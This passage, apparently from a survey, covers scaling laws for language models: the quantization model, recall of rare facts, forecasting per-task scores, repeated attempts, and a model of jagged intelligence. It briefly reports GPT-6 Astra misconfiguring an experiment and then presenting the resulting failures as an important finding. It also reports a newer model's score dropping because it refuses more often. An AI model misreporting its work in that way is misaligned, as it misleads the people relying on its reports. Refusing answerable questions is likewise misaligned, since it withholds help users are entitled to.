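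In this theory, a failure persists when the task requires a skill that neither the smaller nor the larger model has learned. With the same exponent, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters, as in Llama 2, adds skills up to about 12 times rarer than the rarest one the smaller model has learned, and both models lack any skill rarer than that.

The list of missing skills is also very long. For about 30% of predictions, a model that had learned the million most common skills would still lack the one it needed. The millionth skill would matter for only about one token in 40 million, so learning it would have no visible effect on the loss curve.

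Data can limit learning too. If a model must see at least τ examples of a skill to learn it, a skill 100 times rarer requires 100 times as much text. The table shows what the theory requires for two values of α. The Pythia exponent appears to come from a fit without a floor, while Hoffmann and colleagues found the exponent 0.34 after subtracting a floor.

| Rarity compared with the last skill learned | Parameters, α = 0.083 | Parameters, α = 0.34 | Training text |
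|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | 8 times | 6 times | 10 times |
| 100 times rarer | 70 times | 31 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times rarer | 590 times | 170 times | 1,000 times |

### Parity tasks and single tokens

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input contains 500 control bits, which specify the subtask, and 100 task bits. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular task bits is odd or even. For example, if a subtask uses bits 2, 7 and 30, and these are 1, 1 and 0, the answer is "even". Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

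The team trained networks with 10 to 500 neurons. The average loss fell roughly as a power law in network size, but the loss on each subtask stayed high up to a certain size and then dropped abruptly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The curves for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random starting parameters influenced which subtasks a network learned. The experiment shows that many abrupt changes can add up to a smooth average. It cannot show that language works this way, because the team designed the task to consist of separate skills with power-law frequencies.

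The simple version fits real text poorly. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. If each prediction depended on just one skill, the losses would cluster around two values, a and b, but they did not. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them. Most of the average loss came from tokens to which the model had given a probability of roughly one in 32 to one in 1,000, which is a loss of about 5 to 10 bits.

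On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting the latter tokens depends on several skills, each of which lowers the loss a little. Their theory would then still fit the results, but it would be harder to test, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that it may be simpler to assume that learning is gradual. Even the abrupt drops could be random variation between training runs, since they trained only one model of each size.

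Wang and colleagues did find a single drop between two plateaus for most tokens, but their largest model was only about 15 times the size of their smallest, while the largest Pythia model is more than 300 times the size of the smallest. A token whose loss falls in several steps over the wider range might show only one step over the narrower range.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for individual skills inside the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same skill. Many of the 400 groups made sense, including one made up of tokens that continued number sequences.

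Group sizes fell with rank with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The team puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44. This range includes both columns of the table above, so the match only weakly supports the theory. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also points out that researchers can identify quanta only after training and that the groups often correspond to no interpretable skill. Without a list of skills fixed in advance, almost any failure can count as a missing skill.

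The simple theory also implies that a larger model has every skill a smaller one has. This conflicts with the BERT results, in which larger models reliably failed some examples that smaller ones got right. A missing skill also doesn't explain why a model fails to follow ten instructions together when it can follow each one alone.

### Recall of rare facts

Facts are a better test case than most skills because a model usually can't work out an obscure founding date from other things it knows. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention the relevant entity. Their results for the BLOOM family also showed accuracy on rare facts rising almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, as Li notes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).

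*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains why some of these errors should occur at any model size. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often a model will be asked about one that never appeared. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model that always answers should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. More parameters cannot supply the missing facts, though a model could avoid the errors by answering "I don't know."

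Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of size and frequency together. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether the references were real and accurate, and another model judged their relevance. For 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, this formula explained 60% of the variation in quality:

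quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the parameter count in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Under this formula, a model needs about four times the parameters to do equally well on a topic with a hundredth as many works, far less than the 70 times in the quantization model. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a topic with more works also has more separate facts to learn, and each fact may not appear much more often. Another reason is that the models could choose the best-known references on each topic.

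The papers that models recalled support the idea that common facts come first as model size increases. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, produced only 22 verifiable references out of 215, and eight of its nine on political science were the same book with different publication years.

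Models of all sizes often recalled references only in part, citing real papers with the wrong year, journal or co-author. But a reference consists of several facts, and a model could still learn each one suddenly.

Smith and colleagues argue that rare topics remain a problem even for the largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, though their published formula gives about 33 trillion. But DeepSeek's scores across all 24 topics were almost unrelated to the number of works on each topic (correlation 0.02). The low score on rural school dropout therefore looks like an exception, and it comes from a single list of ten references.

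Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. In a separate check led by the other four authors, the service agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings and never accepted a fabricated reference.

Li tested a wider range of facts with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, later removing 89 ambiguous ones. Across 93 open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, overall accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The gains differed greatly by level:

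| Level of obscurity | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 |

Size makes the most difference for moderately obscure facts, because most models have already learned the best-known facts and few have learned the most obscure ones. If a test had only level 7 questions, scale would seem to hardly help, even though the same models are learning many facts at levels 3 to 5.

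Li's method partly builds in this pattern, because he set each question's level by which of six reference models could answer it. A level 3 question, for instance, is one that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly and a 7-billion-parameter one missed. Li also dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker reference model answered them correctly and a stronger one did not. He treats this as a sign that a question is ambiguous, but these are also the questions that could show larger models losing facts that smaller ones know.

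Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Reasoning before answering added 2.3 points on average but did not help with the most obscure facts. Li also counts refusals as failures, which can lower the scores of newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, down from 73.5% for Opus 4.6, and he attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals. If newer open models also refuse more often, their scores may understate their factual knowledge.

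More exposure to facts can make up for a smaller model size. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes a model trained on 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text and a greatly expanded version of Wikipedia. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.2 to 23.5, surpassing Llama 3.1 405B. The original model therefore had room for many more facts. Its failures came from how it had encountered them in training, which comparing model sizes alone would not reveal.

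Larger models can also learn only part of what there is to know about a rare subject. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests recall with 1,094 questions about little-known facts, each with more than one verified answer. As Qwen3.5 grew from 2 to 397 billion parameters, the share of questions on which it recalled no verified answer fell from 81% to 9%, but the share on which it recalled all of them rose only from 2% to 32%. On the remaining 59% of questions, the largest version recalled some verified answers but not all. A benchmark that accepted any correct answer would count these partial recalls as successes.

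### Learning from limited text

If a skill is rare because the training text contains few examples of it, developers might try training on the same text several times. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million unique tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, they tuned the training settings, including the number of passes through the text.

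In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, parameters and data have separate terms, so a given amount of extra text should lower the loss equally for models of every size. In these experiments, extra text helped larger models more. A formula based on the quantization model allows for this:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

U is the number of unique tokens and E is the floor. The expression in brackets is roughly the inverse of the number of skills a model can learn. When the text contains too few examples, the second term dominates and extra parameters barely lower the loss. Xu and colleagues also tried a version called SoftQ, which adds a constant for how sharply the limit shifts from parameters to data. The table shows the typical error of each formula, in units of loss.

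| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 combinations | Predicting results for 400 million tokens | Another team's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quantization | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quantization formula fits better than the older one and uses fewer constants. This is good evidence that model size and data interact, but weak evidence that skills are discrete. The theory gives the limits for unlimited data and unlimited parameters, and Xu and colleagues chose a convenient curve to connect them. A theory of gradual learning might lead to a similar formula.

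The derivation assumes that repeating the text adds no new rare skills, because a model needs a minimum number of different examples to learn each one. If this is correct, a skill with too few examples in the text will stay missing however large the model is and however often it sees the text. The experiments did not test this assumption directly, and it is doubtful for facts, since Li cites work by Lu and colleagues in which models memorised more facts with more passes through the data. The assumption is more plausible for skills a model has to apply to new cases, since memorising three examples of a rare grammatical form may not teach the rule.

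### Competition, interference and gradual learning

Rare skills may also be easier to learn than their frequency suggests. Michaud and colleagues suggest that when training passes through the text only once, the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. The network began to improve rapidly on it just after mastering the common one, a pattern the team calls the domino effect.

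They trace the effect to the optimiser. In the simplest case they studied, each step changes every parameter by the same fixed amount, and the gradient determines only whether it goes up or down. The common task has the larger gradient and at first determines nearly all of these directions. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient almost disappears, and the rare task's gradient determines the directions, with steps as large as before. Under ordinary gradient descent, where smaller gradients produce smaller steps, the wait to learn the rare task grows in proportion to its rarity. The widely used optimiser Adam falls between the two.

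Liu and colleagues summarise this competition in an equation:

du_i/dt = −η·p_i·u_i / (Σ_j p_j·u_j + N₀)

Here u_i is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, p_i is the skill's frequency, η is the learning speed, and N₀ represents wasted effort. The equation implies that when a network has learned 99% of a common skill, it has learned 37% of a skill that is one tenth as frequent and about 5% of a skill that is one hundredth as frequent. A network in this model can therefore learn part of a skill, while in the quantization model each skill is either fully learned or not learned at all.

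The domino effect was clear only for the first few skills, and only when frequency fell steeply with rank. With flatter distributions, learning looked smoother. The frequencies that Michaud and colleagues infer for language are near the flat end of the range Liu and colleagues tested, so the model is consistent with the gradual improvement on most Pythia tokens. The model also suggests that training a language model for longer, without making it larger, could remove some failures on rare skills.

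Smith and colleagues explain rare failures by interference between facts. A network stores more facts than it has independent dimensions, so their representations overlap. It can recall a fact only if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference from others:

signal > 1/√(number of dimensions)

Frequent exposure strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. With four times as many dimensions, a model can recover a fact stored half as strongly. In this account, a model that fails on a rare fact may have stored it too weakly to retrieve it. The team uses this account to motivate its S-shaped curve, which other theories could also produce.

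*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) keeps skills discrete but lets them require different numbers of parameters, with a separate number for skills that a given architecture cannot express. The average loss still follows a power law with the same floor, but the number of parameters these inexpressible skills require affects how quickly the loss falls with size. If they require more parameters than other skills, a model has room for fewer skills in total, so a more expressive architecture could reach a rare skill at a smaller size.

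*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* proposes a theory that combines discrete and gradual learning. Data can form separate clusters that a model learns one after another, as in the quantization model. Data can also lie on one continuous surface, which larger models fit more closely. On such a surface, a failure would be an area of poor fit that shrinks gradually as models grow.

### Experiments that could separate the theories

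To test whether skills appear all at once, researchers could train many models at each of several closely spaced sizes and compare their losses on individual tokens. The average loss might fall smoothly even if skills are discrete, because chance could affect the size at which each run acquires a skill, so the spread between runs would be more informative. If a skill is discrete, some models near the threshold would have a low loss and others a high one, with few in between, whereas gradual learning would give most of them similar intermediate losses. The PolyPythias models, which include several seeds at each size, would allow a small version of this test.

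Researchers could measure how a fact's frequency affects the number of parameters needed to learn it by adding invented facts to the training text at chosen frequencies. The quantization model with α = 0.083 predicts that learning a fact 100 times rarer takes about 70 times the parameters, while the fit by Smith and colleagues suggests about four times. Researchers could also repeat some facts word for word and reword others each time to test whether models need different examples or just more exposure.

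Wrong answers could help distinguish interference from missing knowledge. Suppose the training text rarely mentions that an invented scientist was born in Oslo, but often mentions that a similarly named one was born in Rome. If interference causes the failure, the model should often answer "Rome" for the first scientist, and a probe might still find "Oslo" in its internal activations. If the model never learned the fact, the probe should find no trace of "Oslo". Venkatesh's probes have recovered correct counts from models that gave wrong ones, so at least some failures occur even though the model has the information it needs.

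## Forecasting single tasks and single questions

A developer can predict a large model's average loss quite accurately from a series of small models. The large model's score on a single task is harder to predict, and which questions it will get wrong is harder still. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. A method that sorts questions by difficulty has since forecast a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55 percentage points. But it makes no separate forecast for questions that every small model always fails, so a developer cannot use it to predict which of those failures will persist.

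### Regular and irregular tasks

Forecasters often work in two steps. They predict the large model's loss from a scaling law, then convert the loss into a task score with a second curve, which they fit to small models. A common choice for the second curve is

y = a·e^(c·x) + b

Here y is the task score, x is the loss on held-out text (the validation text), and a, b and c are fitted constants. If the formula holds, plotting the score against e^(c·x) gives a straight line, which is easy to extend to larger models.

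Lourie and colleagues checked how often this works, using results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into six types by the shape of their curves. The table illustrates each type with invented scores for a task with four answer options.

| Type | Scores of five models, smallest to largest (%) |
|---|---|
| Predictable | 30, 38, 45, 51, 56 |
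| Inverse | 40, 37, 33, 30, 28 |
| Nonmonotonic | 30, 38, 43, 37, 31 |
| Noisy | 30, 43, 36, 52, 47 |
| Trendless | 26, 24, 27, 25, 26 |
| Breakthrough | 25, 25, 26, 48, 70 |

CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in these results. The "not" questions from the Inverse Scaling Prize are an example of the inverse type. The breakthrough type is especially hard to forecast because the scores of the first three models show no sign of the jump.

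Gadre and colleagues had drawn a more optimistic conclusion from the same models. Held and colleagues note that Gadre's study reported smooth scaling in aggregate, while Lourie and colleagues looked at each task separately. Both results can be correct because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel in an average.

The figure of 18 out of 46 also depends on how researchers run the tests. Ten of the tasks appear in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues compared the two studies using 200 saved versions of the second study's models, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Three tasks behaved differently between the studies. CommonsenseQA improved smoothly in the second study, which used more answer options. BoolQ showed no trend there, but only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the shape of the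 rise and the amount of noise differed greatly. Whether a task counts as irregular therefore depends partly on the models and the prompt, and some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular in another experiment.

The choice of validation text also matters, because it can reverse a forecaster's conclusions about models trained on different text, even when the task scores stay the same. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. RedPajama contains more code than C4, so its models probably have a low loss on code without being any better at everyday English. On CoQA, a test of questions in a conversation, changing the validation text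 reversed which collection looked better.

### All-or-nothing scores and prompt formats

Held and colleagues attribute most of the disorder to the tests. Accuracy gives a model full credit if the right answer is its first choice and none if it is a close second. Suppose every question in a task has two options, and five models of increasing size give the right one these probabilities:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
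|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 30% | 38% | 46% | 54% | 62% |
| Loss on the answer | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The probability rises by eight points from each model to the next and the loss falls smoothly, but accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% between the third and fourth models. Most real tasks contain questions of varying difficulty, so the probability of a correct answer passes 50% at different model sizes for different questions. If a fifth of the questions passed 50% at each size, accuracy would rise in a straight line. The shape of an accuracy curve thus depends on both how difficulty is spread across the questions and how fast the models improve.

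Held and colleagues identify prompt format as the other cause. They tested three formats on MMLU. In the first, the prompt includes lettered options, and the score depends on the probability of each letter. In the second, the prompt omits the options, and the score depends on the probability of each answer's text. In the third, the prompt includes the lettered options, and the score depends on the probability of the letter and text together.

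| Format | Variation in loss explained by scale | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 28% | 82.0% |
| Text, no options shown | 68% | 57.7% |
| Letter and text | 61% | 81.3% |

The letter format gives high accuracy but a loss that is hard to predict, perhaps because small models have not yet learned to answer with a letter. In the text format, a model may instead divide its probability among several wordings of the right answer. If the right option is "car", a model might give 20% to "car", 30% to "automobile" and 25% to the wrong option, "lorry". Since "automobile" is not an option, "lorry" scores highest and the model is marked wrong. The third format largely avoids both problems.

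With that format, Held and colleagues could predict MMLU loss from compute, and then accuracy from loss using an S-shaped curve. The curve also matched results from OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that they had not used to fit it. This is good evidence that MMLU scores, which some researchers had called unpredictable, follow a regular pattern.

Predicting where the S-shaped curve turns upward is harder. To fit the curve, Held and colleagues added an 8-billion-parameter model, much larger than those in their main experiment. A forecaster with only small models would have had less information about the steep part, which is why Lourie and colleagues treat breakthrough tasks as hard to forecast even though the curves for these tasks have a regular shape. Smoother scoring also cannot make a real decline look like progress, because if larger models give the right answer a lower probability, their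 loss on it rises.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lourie and colleagues describe current practice and expect that better techniques may overcome some of its difficulties. Held and colleagues demonstrate one such technique, mainly on MMLU, and report that the same principles work for various other tasks. Rerunning the 46 tasks with Held and colleagues' format and scoring would show how many of the 28 irregular curves come from the tests themselves.

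### Grouping questions by pass rate

Even a well-designed benchmark mixes questions on which models improve at different rates. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore group questions with similar performance curves and forecast each group separately. The ByteDance team trained nine models of 122 million to 70 billion parameters on the same mixture of data, with more data for the larger models. They used the eight smaller models to forecast the performance of the largest.

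The team first measures each question's pass rate in each small model, using 100 randomly sampled answers. To reduce noise, they repeat this with versions of the model saved shortly before and after, and average the three pass rates. A question's difficulty profile is the list of its pass rates as the models grow, such as 0, 0, 2, 5, 15, 30, 48 and 65%. According to the paper, the profiles exclude the 70-billion-parameter model's results, but in an appendix each profile has nine entries, one more than the number of small models used for the forecasts.

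A clustering algorithm then groups questions with similar profiles. It limits how far a question can be from the centre of its group and requires at least ten questions per group. Some questions don't fit into any group. These make up 34% of BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 4% of MMLU-Pro.

For each group, the team fits a curve that relates accuracy to training compute C:

accuracy = g + (1 − g)·e^(−a·C^(−b) − c)

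The constant g is the accuracy from guessing, a and b determine how accuracy rises, and c sets its ceiling. The formula comes from the scaling law for loss. A model's probability of producing a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the answer's tokens. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is about 0.50. The total loss on the answer is the negative natural logarithm of this product, about 0.69, so the probability equals e^(−loss). If the loss falls towards a floor as a power law, the probability follows the formula above.

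This works best when the questions in a group are alike, because accuracy depends on the average probability and the scaling law predicts the average loss. Suppose a model has losses of 0.1 and 2.3 on two questions. Its probabilities of answering correctly are 90% and 10%, an average of 50%. If the loss on both were 1.2, the average loss would be the same but the average probability would be only 30%, so a forecaster who knows only the average loss cannot distinguish the two cases.

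The next step discards groups whose curves hardly rise or have a very low ceiling. One rule requires c to be below 1. For questions a model cannot guess, this excludes every group with a predicted ceiling under about 37%. A group that models of any size will mostly fail would therefore drop out, even if its curve fitted the data perfectly. The remaining questions form the predictable subset, which contains 94% of MMLU-Pro, 77% of MATH and 53% of BBH.

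Finally, the team converts the forecast for the subset into one for the whole benchmark. It fits a smooth curve relating the small models' subset scores to their whole-benchmark scores, and adds Qwen2-72B, an existing model about the target's size, as a reference point. If models that score 80% on the subset typically score 65% on the whole benchmark, a forecast of 80% becomes 65%.

The table compares the errors for the 70-billion-parameter model, in percentage points, across eight benchmarks.

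| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict loss, then accuracy | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| One curve from compute to accuracy | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| A curve with several segments | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Groups, without the final conversion | 2.24 | 5.26 |
| Full method | 1.55 | 2.68 |

The method that predicts task scores from average loss did worst on average, and the team's preliminary experiments suggest why. At the same training loss, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones on the CEval benchmark, and changing how the learning rate fell during training changed scores on GSM8K. These results conflict with the view that models with equal loss have similar capabilities regardless of size.

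The full method's advantage is real but may be smaller than the table suggests. Qwen2-72B already had scores close to the target's, and assuming that the new model would match it on every benchmark would have given an average error of 2.6 points, lower than that of any older method. The full method uses the reference point only in its last step, but the team found that it significantly improved the forecast for MATH. The choice of clustering algorithm also matters a great deal, because four alternatives gave average errors between 2.5 and 3.4 points, roughly the same as using one curve for the whole benchmark. With only one large model of this kind to predict, it is hard to know how much of the favoured algorithm's advantage is due to luck.

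Xu and colleagues also used the difficulty groups they had found with ordinary models to forecast the benchmark scores of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Over seven benchmarks, the forecasts had an average error of 3.11 points and a largest error of 8.11, compared with an average of 3.95 for the single curve. The groups seem to carry over to a different architecture, but with some loss of accuracy.

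Questions with no trend get no forecast of their own. Before forming the groups, the team removes questions with a pass rate of zero in every small model, because the data don't indicate when a larger model might start to succeed. It later drops groups that show no trend. The final conversion accounts for all these questions together, assuming they relate to the predictable ones much as they do in existing models. If the large model solved 20 of them, the benchmark forecast could be exactly right regardless of which 20 they were.

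This step leaves out information that a developer interested in fine-grained failure regions needs. If no small model can answer a narrow group of questions, the large model's pass rate on them might stay at zero or start to rise, and the method can't predict which. The zeros are also uncertain, because a model with no successes in 300 sampled answers could still have a true pass rate of up to about 1%.

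### Repeated attempts and the hardest problems

Very low pass rates can also determine the shape of an average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked this out for repeated attempts at the same problems. They used existing results from Pythia models that had tried 128 problems from MATH up to 10,000 times each. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is

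(1 − p)^k

This falls exponentially with k, and the results for single problems follow that pattern. The average over all the problems falls much more slowly, as a power law. (Strictly, the power law applies to the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the average failure rate when failures are rare.)

The simplest case has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

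∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

For large k, this is close to 1/k, so making ten times as many attempts cuts the failures to about a tenth. The table compares it with three single problems.

| Attempts | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% | Average over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.003% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

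The curve in the last column is an average that no single problem follows. It falls slowly because, as attempts increase, more of the remaining failures come from problems with low success rates. After 100 attempts, the model has almost certainly solved every problem with a reasonable success rate. Problems with success rates below 5% make up a twentieth of the total but account for 99% of the remaining failures.

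Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the average failure rate after k attempts follows a power law k^(−b) if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Evenly spread success rates correspond to b = 1, and a smaller b means more problems are extremely hard. Halving the average failure rate takes about twice as many attempts when b is 1, but about ten times as many when b is 0.3.

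This gives forecasters a better method than extending the average curve. They can estimate the distribution of success rates from a limited number of attempts, then use it to calculate how the average will change. In tests on simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the usual error, which is equivalent to needing 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. Like grouping questions by pass rate, the method builds the overall forecast from results on individual questions.

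The exponent cannot be used to identify which problems are hard, because it depends only on how many success rates lie close to zero. Very hard problems are also difficult to distinguish from impossible ones. If 2% of the problems had a success rate of exactly zero, the average failure rate would eventually level off at 2%. But after 10,000 failed attempts, a problem that the model can never solve looks the same as one it solves once in a million attempts. The estimator counts the problems with no successful attempts and assumes that their success rates continue the distribution seen in the others.

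All of this concerns repeated attempts by a model with a fixed number of parameters. The exponential law for each problem follows from the independence of the attempts. A larger model changes p, and no comparable rule determines by how much. In the quantization model, a power law also comes from adding up many unlike parts, but this requires assumptions about how skills are distributed and how many parameters each one needs.

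### High index scores and real work

Researchers often combine many benchmarks into a single index, which adds another layer of averaging. A model can do well on such an index and still fall short in a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two at the top of Epoch's combined benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

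*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in October, in which graders checked each piece of work against the requirements they would apply to an employee's. A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the requirements, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. A model may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that it is 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

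Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this round included 11 tasks in five areas, such as graphic design and research planning. Each model had one attempt per task and roughly the same background information as a new employee. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had similar index scores (166 and 169) and the same average on the tasks (65%), but neither measure shows which requirements a model will fail to meet.

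Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths, so the one with the lower overall score may be the better choice for a particular task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164 in an earlier version of the index. Astra set a record in mathematics with 170, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

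An overall score based on work tasks can hide the same kind of weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

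## A model of gaps in coverage

Researchers call uneven strengths like those of GPT-6 Astra jagged intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes this mathematically, using an AI system that has the answers at scattered points and estimates the rest. Gans concludes that scaling raises average quality without removing the jaggedness, but in his model only the relative differences between tasks last. The share of tasks with a serious error falls quickly towards zero, so explaining persistent failures requires a further assumption.

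The term became popular in July 2024, when Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used it to describe models that could solve complex mathematics problems but could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) credits him with coining it. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, quotes the exchange that followed. Ethan Mollick replied within minutes that he and his colleagues had written about a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

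The failures people have in mind have changed since then. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Simple errors have become rarer but still occur. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants. The team built the test from prompts that at least one of five models had failed, so models probably do better on ordinary simple questions.

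### Known points along a line

Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer to each task is a number that drifts along the line like a random walk, so the expected squared difference between two answers equals the distance between the tasks. The system knows the right answers at certain points and interpolates between neighbouring ones in a straight line. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

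error = d·(X − d)/X

In a gap of length X, the error is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it is X/4. Its average over the gap is X/6. In a gap of length 8, the error is 0.875 at a distance of 1 from either end and 2 in the middle, while in a gap of length 2 it never exceeds 0.5. A fine-grained failure region would be the middle of a long gap with well-covered tasks on both sides.

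Gans illustrates the effect of uneven gaps with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who wants the average to be below 6 metres should not cross, even though the bridge looks safe by the plain average.

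In the full model, the known points lie at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The gaps then follow an exponential distribution, which has a mean of 1/λ and a mean square of 2/λ². A task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, in proportion to the gap's length, so the average gap around a task is

E[X²]/E[X] = (2/λ²)/(1/λ) = 2/λ

Since the average error in a gap is a sixth of its length, the expected error is 1/(3λ). Assuming that tasks fall in gaps of average length would give 1/(6λ), half the true value.

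A benchmark makes this mistake only if it gives every gap equal weight. Gans argues that many benchmarks come close to doing so because they average over a fixed list of subjects or tasks. But subjects are not the same as gaps, and a test built from real user requests would include long gaps as often as users encounter them. He also assumes users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, but people probably ask more often about things that are common in the training text, where coverage is good. If walkers spent 80% of their time on the short spans, their average would be 3.2 metres, and the plain average would make the bridge look more dangerous than it is.

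### What denser points change

Gans models scaling as an increase in λ, which represents parameters, training data, search tools or anything else that improves coverage. Doubling λ halves the average error, but jaggedness persists in the sense that gap lengths vary just as much relative to their mean. Their standard deviation always equals their mean, so the average gap around a task is still twice the average gap overall.

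The bridge shows how limited that sense is. With twice as many pylons, the spans are 1 and 4 metres long, and people still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones. But the longest span is now well under 6 metres, so the walker who refused to cross before can safely walk anywhere on it.

The full model behaves similarly. A task at relative position t in its gap, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, has an error of X·t(1 − t). From this, Gans derives the share of tasks whose error is within a tolerance q. The share that exceeds the tolerance is

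∫₀¹ (1 + r)·e^(−r) dt, where r = λq/(t(1 − t))

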